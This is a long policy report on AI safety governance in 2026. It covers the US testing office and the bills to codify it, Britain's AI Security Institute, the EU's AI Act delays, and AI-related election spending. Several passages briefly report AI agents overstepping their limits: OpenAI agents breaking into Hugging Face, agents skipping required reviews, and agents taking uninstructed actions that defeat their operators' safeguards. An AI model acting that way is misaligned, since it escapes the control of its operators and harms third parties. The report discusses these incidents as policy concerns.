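On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The pledges that Biden obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023, which included testing their models before release, had no legal force either. The promise of an auditor goes further than those pledges, and outsiders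 can check whether each company has appointed one by the end-of-December deadline.

### Why Congress has not made CAISI permanent

Bills to write the office into law have had support from both parties since 2024. Two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced the earlier Senate bill in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a nearly 270-page draft of the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

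The draft also limited states' power to regulate AI in a way most Democrats would not accept, so it was split into separate bills. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the CAISI bill. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that it authorises $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer adds that a House rule kept the bill within a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

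The $20 million was less than the president had requested before Mythos appeared.

| Figure | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| The same, with half of the two-year loan | About $15 million |
| House Science Committee's bill | $20 million |
| IFP's limited version | $26 million |
| Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's full version | Up to $84 million |
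| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million |

Even the lower amount would not be guaranteed. An authorisation permits spending, but Congress still has to provide the money in a separate bill each year.

The bill then waited for a vote by the full House. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the floor. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. By the start of that month, there was no sign that codification had passed. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe them as eager to work on AI but not yet agreed on how.

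Transformer argues that codifying CAISI in law would protect it from political influence and help it recruit. It would also make the office harder to abolish, but most of what went wrong in 2026 could still have happened under a law that only established the office and described its work. The White House could have removed Burns, told staff not to publish and made decisions about Mythos without them. To prevent this, Congress would also have to give the director a fixed term or require CAISI to publish its findings. Codification alone would not require any company to submit a model either.

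On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine them, with a possible 30-day extension. A company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but it could release the model if the government missed its deadline. This duty would be much stronger than the one Trump revoked, and ending it would take an Act of Congress.

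### What continued and what the administration rebuilt

The six checks of durability give different answers about these two years.

| Check | December 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Mandate | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | Security risks, comparison with foreign models, opposition to regulation abroad |
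| Budget | Up to $10 million from Congress | Up to $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2026, plus a share of the loan |
| Staff | Permanent director | Acting director, after one dismissal and one resignation in 2026 |
| Actual practice | Voluntary tests before release, with some results published | Voluntary tests before release with more companies, but few published results |
| Legal duty | Companies report large training runs and test results | No general federal duty |

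The latest renaming shows why a new name is poor evidence of a change in policy. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Morales (2026) reports in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump thought AI had a branding problem. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* cites Marine Corps guidance that the new term covers the same technologies and leaves the rules on security, privacy and responsible use unchanged. CAISSI's mandate is also almost word for word the one that CAISI received in 2025.

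A small technical office kept working without a break, and companies remained willing to cooperate with it. Neither the office's work nor the companies' cooperation depended on Biden's order. The office cost little, companies found its advice useful, and its work could serve the government whether a president cared about China or safety. When Mythos appeared, the government already had people who knew how to test such a model.

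In January 2025, the new administration dropped White House support for checking AI models before release. It rebuilt that support from May 2026, with different officials in charge and hacking as the main concern. This restored the expectation that the government should see powerful models early, but not compulsory reporting. Most of the published results that would let outsiders judge the tests are also gone.

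Loss of control also returned to federal policy as a security issue. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules or safeguards. The AI system itself causes the harm, rather than someone attacking a computer system as in an ordinary cyber incident. The agencies advise developers to use independent auditors, prepare ways to shut agents down quickly, and expect agents to find weaknesses in their controls. Such incidents are close to the third danger in Biden's order, which CAISI's mandate had left out. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier, so officials could now treat the danger as a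 demonstrated risk.

CAISSI's independence is now less secure than its work. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three of the office's senior officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the office more attention and perhaps more money.

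Both sides may be right. The testers had little influence on the decisions about Mythos while they worked at a distance from the White House, but influence that depends on access to one president's advisers can disappear when those advisers leave. CAISI survived the last change of government partly because it was a technical unit inside NIST that neither party had much reason to close. If voters come to see it as part of Trump's White House, his successor may have reason to close it.

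## What survived political change in Britain and the European Union?

Britain's testing institute has kept its funding, its chair and most of its subjects through two changes of prime minister. Labour's promised law on the most powerful models has not appeared. The European Union already had a law when its priorities changed. In 2026 it postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI by 12 to 16 months, but left the duties on developers of general-purpose models in force.

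### How Sunak's taskforce became an institute

The British government's white paper of March 2023 mentioned existential risk from AI only briefly, describing it as high-impact but unlikely. The next month Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warned in the *Financial Times* that a race towards "God-like AI" could destroy humanity. By the summer Rishi Sunak's government had made him chair of a new Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million to spend. Ministers had first wanted the taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability, but under Hogarth it concentrated on safety. By September its name had changed to the Frontier AI Taskforce.

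Outside institutes supplied the taskforce with people, tests and ideas. Its partners included ARC's evaluation team, which became METR, and the Center for AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio joined the taskforce's advisory board alongside national security figures. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor with a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy, joined as a researcher. Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's research agency ARIA, advised the taskforce and prepared the Bletchley summit. In June he had told an effective altruism conference that people who cared about AI safety should look for jobs or secondments in government.

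The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, arranged to lend its head of AI policy to the science department one day a week. It had also worked with GovAI and staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on a paper that explored licences for the most powerful models, and had presented the paper to Sunak's advisers.

Hogarth had invested in Anthropic, and most of the taskforce's new partners had received money from donors linked to effective altruism. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, thought the taskforce gave industry too much of a voice and distracted the government from present harms. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had reservations about secondments from groups like his own because such close ties would make it hard to trust their objectivity.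 The government denied that effective altruism had shaped its policy.

On 2 November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth stayed as chair, the advisory board carried over and Sunak promised funding for the rest of the decade. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind welcomed the institute, as did a senior executive at Meta. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Supporting the institute therefore required little of the companies, which would share information voluntarily.

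### Two new prime ministers

Labour won the July 2024 general election under Keir Starmer, and Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. The institute did mostly well on the six checks of durability.

| Check | November 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute, since February 2025 |
| Mandate | Misuse, harms to society including bias, weak safeguards, loss of control | Much the same, but without bias |
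| Budget | £100 million to start the taskforce | £66 million a year |
| Staff | A team built in four months | More than 100 technical staff, with the same chair |
| Actual practice | Plans to test models before release | Tests before release, with access in doubt in September 2026 |
| Legal duty on developers | None | None |

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, gave the institute its new name days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit declaration. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023, one of its four main areas of testing had included discrimination, biased outputs and privacy. People who had hoped it would examine unfair decisions about jobs or benefits could no longer expect its support. The AI Security Institute now lists cyber-attack, safeguards, alignment, human control of AI, autonomy, influence over people's views and the resilience of society.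 It therefore still covers loss of control, which the American testing body's mandate left out.

The institute's budget looks secure, though the initial £100 million and the annual £66 million are not directly comparable. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Ministers have not said how much of this the institute will receive.

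Continuity of staff has probably helped. Hogarth has been chair under three prime ministers. The director, Henry de Zoete, advised Sunak on AI, and the vice-chair, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI before advising a later prime minister. All three know how Downing Street works and whom to call there. Leung's career also shows the leadership's close ties to the industry the institute tests.

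Foreign partnerships continued too. Britain and Canada agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety in May 2024, under Sunak. In May 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced that Starmer's government had signed an agreement with Australia. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* records that Burnham's government renewed the Canadian agreement in October 2026. The institute even seems to have outlasted the department that housed it, since a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade now covers science.

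### The institute's access and its influence

Access to unreleased models is much less secure because it depends on decisions made in the United States, as became clear in September 2026, when the White House demanded to review American models first. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute wrote that month that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

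Accounts of this episode differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testing bodies abroad, but British ministers never confirmed this. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. He was confident that access would continue but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any arrangement was.

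The institute has also continued to publish, while the American testing body had to stop releasing most of its assessments. The institute found, for example, that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* lists this among the findings behind the prime minister's change of tone that November.

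AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office, according to the *Financial Times*, cited in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* He told MPs on 30 November that he'd had to be persuaded to put an AI minister in the Cabinet. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that he also read them passages from a letter he had received that weekend. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) said they believed that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but stressed that they were highly uncertain. Burnham published the letter, set up a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

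The letter arrived just after a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham said AI tools had enabled, so no one can tell how much the letter achieved on its own. But the institute's directors could write to the prime minister as his own officials, while an outside group with the same warning would have needed a meeting or press coverage to reach him. The government that created the directors' jobs had asked for such advice three years earlier.

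### Why the bill never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, repeated the aim but did not list a bill. In November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence.

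In early 2025 ministers held the bill back, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the new Trump administration. By that summer they were considering a broader bill that would also cover copyright, an issue musicians and publishers were fighting the government over. This meant waiting for another session of Parliament. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 did not list a frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

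Ministers could create the institute simply by funding and announcing it. A bill needs parliamentary time, and other groups can use it to pursue their own disputes, as happened with copyright. The institute also relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, whereas a bill would have imposed legal duties on a few American firms while Britain was trying to stay on good terms with Washington.

Each prime minister also found a different use for the institute. Sunak could present Britain as a world leader in AI safety, Starmer's ministers could emphasise crime and national security, and Burnham now offers its expertise to other countries. A bill offered them fewer immediate benefits. The institute may have weakened the case for legislation, because ministers could say the arrangement worked as long as companies submitted their models voluntarily.

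That argument was harder to make after September 2026. In November, the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which praised the institute but found that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents. The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs want a bill in the next session and a regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks, pause dangerous training and prohibit a release.

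One advantage of keeping the institute separate from a new regulator is that companies might share more with testers who cannot punish them. But the regulator would need its own technical experts or have to rely on the institute's findings.

A British law alone would not have settled the dispute over access. If Parliament had required companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, and the White House had told them not to, a developer could have obeyed both by staying out of the British market. Britain would have lost the product as well as the test. But the law would have given companies a commercial reason to press Washington for permission, which a voluntary agreement does not provide.

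### Partial substitutes for a frontier law

The government has turned to a bill already in Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October ministers tabled an amendment on AI incidents, with detailed rules and consultation to follow.

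Commentators disagree about how far the new clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it could let the government inspect developers anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. She objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine such broad powers. Miller, whose company found its own AI agents skipping required reviews, thinks the clause does too little. In *Cyber security*, he describes it as a power to gather information after someone has lost control of an agent, and says near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

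Both readings could prove right, because much depends on the later rules. Either way, the bill focuses on the security of essential services, so a developer that supplies none could probably release a dangerous model without coming under it. The bill had not become law by 30 November.

Narayan had promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had announced no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

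The campaign group ControlAI has gone much further and drafted a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September as a private member's bill. Such bills rarely become law without government support, but campaigners can ask MPs to endorse the text.

### What the EU postponed

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. A month later Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published a report that named heavy digital regulation as one cause of Europe's weak competitiveness. The EU changed its priorities while Ursula von der Leyen remained president of the European Commission.

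The first measure to be dropped was the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive. Because it was not yet law, the Commission could do this largely on its own, but it needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to change the AI Act.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause, and the duties for general-purpose models began on time that August. In November, however, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would delay the high-risk rules. The finished law entered into force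 on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, six days before many of those rules would have applied.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
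| AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

Supporters of the delay, including the industry associations DigitalEurope and CCIA Europe, pointed out that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready, and that several member states had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. A company could have faced penalties without knowing what it had to do.

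More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions, including the digital rights network EDRi, opposed the wider package. They saw it as a retreat from fundamental rights under pressure from industry and the American government. The delay also meant that people rejected for a job or a loan by an automated system would wait longer for protection. The missing standards justified some delay, but they don't explain why the companies had also wanted to pause the rules for general-purpose models, even though a code of practice for those models was nearly finished.

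Those rules were easier to keep when the Commission chose what to postpone because they were already in force, most leading developers had signed the code, and the rules applied to a small number of companies, many of them American. The high-risk rules would have affected thousands of European businesses, which could complain to 27 national governments. Few of these businesses had finished preparing, so a delay did them little harm.

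Critics still blame regulation for keeping new models out of Europe. Smith cites GovAI research which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures are weak evidence against frontier AI laws in particular. Britain has no such law, so its 7% must have other causes, such as data protection rules or companies' commercial choices. Only the difference of four percentage points could reflect rules that the EU has and Britain lacks, and the AI Act is just one of those rules.

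### An institute without powers and a law with later deadlines

Britain still has its experts, though they have no authority over companies, while the EU kept its legal duties but moved many of the deadlines. The British arrangement is easier to undo, because a minister could close the institute or cut its budget without new legislation, and developers can legally refuse a test. The EU's duties bind developers until the European Parliament and member states agree to change them. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to law, which gave opponents time to organise and legislators time to add the new ban.

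The EU's law is not necessarily more effective, however. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses, but by December 2026 it had held the power to fine for only four months. Using that power well requires people who can judge whether a company's tests are any good. Britain has spent three years recruiting such people, and its institute tested models before release while the EU was still writing its code of practice.

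In both places, work on catastrophic risks survived better than work on discrimination, which only the broader usage of "AI safety" includes. Britain removed work on bias from its institute's mandate, and the EU postponed rules meant to prevent unfair treatment in hiring and lending but not its rules for the most powerful models. Security was probably easier to defend to governments that wanted growth, and a norm that applies to a few large developers creates fewer opponents than one that affects every employer using AI.

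The EU's new deadlines could also slip. If companies expect another postponement before December 2027, they have less reason to prepare, and their lack of preparation could then become an argument for delaying again.

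## Can the groups keep support in both American parties?

AI safety groups have allies in both American parties, but those allies agree mainly on what they oppose. In 2025 they helped defeat a plan to stop states from regulating AI. When two members of Congress proposed federal safety rules in 2026 in return for limits on state laws, much of the same alliance rejected the offer. Rival donor networks then spent more than $100 million on midterm elections that gave Democrats control of both chambers.

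### Why one party is not enough

A federal law needs a majority in the House of Representatives, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Even if every Democrat supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to bring it to a vote. To override a veto by Donald Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to favour lighter rules.

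Support from only one party is also easy to lose. Trump revoked the reporting duty Joe Biden had imposed on his first day back in office. Democratic governors signed all three state laws on frontier safety frameworks, so a Republican Congress could override those laws without offending any Republican governor who had signed one.

The groups and their partners have therefore used arguments that conservatives already accept. Arguments about rivalry with China appeal to national security hawks, especially on chip exports. In November 2026 both Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. China is a less useful subject with voters. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Politico that her party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems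 made Big Tech a foil*).

Concern for children draws social conservatives to AI safety, and fear of job losses draws unions and some right-wing populists. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, opposed the 2025 plan to block state AI laws. Its *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026) described an AI safety movement among Trump's supporters that threatened to overtake the pro-technology camp in the White House. It cited reports that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted guardrails. The order Trump signed two weeks later set up a testing framework but kept it voluntary.

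Many Republicans also object to Washington telling states what to do. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah and a former Google sales manager, combined this argument with one about child safety. His 2026 bill would have made large developers publish a safety plan, and a child protection plan if minors were likely to use their chatbots.

### The vote that defeated the moratorium

In 2025 Republican leaders put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill, which the House passed in May. Overriding state law in this way is called preemption. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to drop the moratorium. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save it by linking it to federal broadband money.

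Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was worried about the moratorium's effect on laws that protect children online and stop companies from copying musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted such laws, but she then withdrew her support because she thought the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

The margin exaggerates how much support state regulation had. Once the compromise collapsed, senators had little to gain by defending the moratorium, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Many of the moratorium's opponents cared more about children, artists or state powers than about catastrophic risk. Supporters of preemption have since tried to divide them. The White House said it would leave state child-safety laws alone, and later bills in Congress have similar exemptions. If Congress protects those laws, child-safety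 groups will have less reason to fight for California's rules on frontier models.

Preemption returned in several forms after the vote.

| Date | Proposal or action | What it would do to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Justice Department sues states; states with "onerous" AI laws lose some federal broadband money |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
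| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Overrides laws on how developers build models, for three years |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement | Claims that federal rules already override conflicting laws such as Colorado's |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Overrides developer duties in only three areas: risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| November 2026 | Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one |

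The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the executive actions was a statute. They still put pressure on states. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on giving people notice, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. (Colorado had already postponed the original law, so the lawsuits were not the only reason.)

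In Utah, the White House told Republican leaders in February that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but never passed the Senate. Utah's Republican voters apparently didn't hold the dispute against him. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia unseated a state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back.

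### What the Great American AI Act offered

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published their draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June 2026. Its safety rules were stronger than the state laws in several ways. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, the federal testing office. Every six months, the auditor would report on whether the company followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Illinois requires only a yearly compliance audit.

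The draft also treated any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. So, unlike California's law, it would probably have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The standard for auditors defined a model's risk as acceptable if the expected benefits outweighed the catastrophic risk. This was a weakness because a developer could have justified a large risk by predicting huge medical or economic benefits, and auditors would have had to estimate both the benefits and the risk.

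In exchange, states would have lost control over model development for three years, or longer if Congress extended the period. They could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. According to Trahan's office, which Saxena cites, the draft would have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content.

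### Should the groups have accepted the trade?

The draft quickly drew opposition. One safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to the election network Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan.

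In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks this response was a mistake. He says the advertisements ignored the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and that one ended on a candlelight vigil for dead children. In his account, the groups expected public concern and new state laws to bring a better offer later, and they chose to keep the broad alliance that had defeated the moratorium. Most of that alliance, including child-safety groups, unions and populists, would never give up state laws in return for rules on catastrophic risk, so the safety groups could not accept such a trade without losing their allies.

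Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that the next politician who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the alliance on copyright, privacy or jobs might see what happened to Trahan and decide to say nothing. He blames the shortage of organisations more than the existing ones, and wants new donors to fund groups willing to make other bargains.

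Among those who held out, the state lawmakers warned that the technology industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" against state measures. Even a narrow clause can tie a state up in litigation for years, and a three-year freeze could outlast several generations of models. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a Washington panel on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At the same event, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. The groups also risked losing California's law, which was already in force, and New York's, which was due to start in January 2027.

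The bill's later history suggests that holding out at least helped improve the text. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with much narrower preemption. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had opposed the draft, supported the bill. According to a release from Trahan's office, reproduced by Capitol Releases, the narrower clause had met the group's main concern. In a statement from Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, credited researchers, experts and civil society for the improvement. The sponsors have an interest in describing their process as open, but the text clearly shows that the clause changed.

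Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed auditors, also backed the bill. It wanted the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. Industry was less pleased with the new version. TechNet, which represents technology executives, responded by calling the earlier, broader draft "a constructive starting point".

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that went further in letting states keep their own laws. Under "floor preemption", a state could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. The outline also covers AI systems that help to build their successors. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she has not released the full text. This second change came two weeks after Democrats won the House, so criticism alone probably does not explain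 it.

In July the bill had three sponsors from each party, but by 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the new version, and Trahan may proceed without him. Holding out has produced a better text, but the bill may lose the Republican votes it needs to become law. Leicht's argument would look stronger if the bill fails in 2027 for lack of those votes, and weaker if Republicans accept a floor.

### The election spending networks

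Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light federal rules that preempt state laws, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm together gave it $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the couple gave as private individuals. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, advertises in favour of a single national standard.

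Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the network. Its 501(c)(4) non-profit arm, Public First Action, funds three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in early 2026 on condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections. By October, Anthropic's gifts had reached at least $40 million. Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million himself, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

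A third group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future and describes itself as a group of workers and activists. In North Carolina it spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a Republican whom Leading the Future had helped in her primary. Buckhout lost to the incumbent Democrat, Don Davis.

AI company employees have also given directly to candidates. An individual may give a candidate only $3,500 for a primary and $3,500 for a general election, but the campaign decides how to spend the money. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted more than $880,000 from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026. The two largest recipients were Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who wrote the New York and California laws.

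### What the results say about influence

Both large networks claimed success in November. The totals below come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races still open |
| Share elected | 59% | 85% |

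The spending figures are hard to compare with outside counts. Molly White's tracker lists $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, much less than the two networks' combined total. Part of the difference may be money spent on state races or on activities other than campaign advertising.

The win rates are very weak evidence of influence, because each network chose its own races. Suppose a super PAC backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It should expect about 43 winners, more than Leading the Future's 41, even if its money changes no votes. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this strategy "back the winners" and says that groups use it to earn goodwill and improve their record. By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election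 races, according to Sledge.

Leading the Future's main attempt to swing a competitive general election failed. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million to support the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Public First's winners included Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's original AI law and unseated a Republican congressman. But he won in a very good year for Democrats, so Public First's $600,000 may have made no difference.

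The Democratic primary for New York's 12th district in June better shows what such spending can do. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, but he finished second. A win-rate table would count this as a victory for Leading the Future and a loss for Public First. However, the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the district replaced one supporter of regulation with another.

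Leading the Future also lost some of its donors because of the attack. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million gift after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, an investor and the only named donor to its Democratic arm, said in October that he would not give again. That month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Still, the $8.1 million may discourage legislators in other states who saw what happened to Bores from writing AI bills. Leicht believes industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid the subject. Election results don't show this effect, and it is hard to measure because it involves bills that were never introduced.

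Campaign spending does not guarantee that winning candidates will support a donor's positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor, who then supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. But a friendly legislator can be useful without supporting everything a donor wants. Only 41 senators are needed to block a bill, so access is more useful to a network that wants less regulation than to one that needs a new law.

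### Does the money make safety partisan or serve Anthropic?

Critics worry that Anthropic's money will turn AI safety into a Democratic cause, and some of the evidence supports them. Anthropic's employees gave most to two Democrats, the company was in an open dispute with the Trump administration, and most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. One was Rhett Marques in Alabama, whose primary campaign got $960,000 from Public First.

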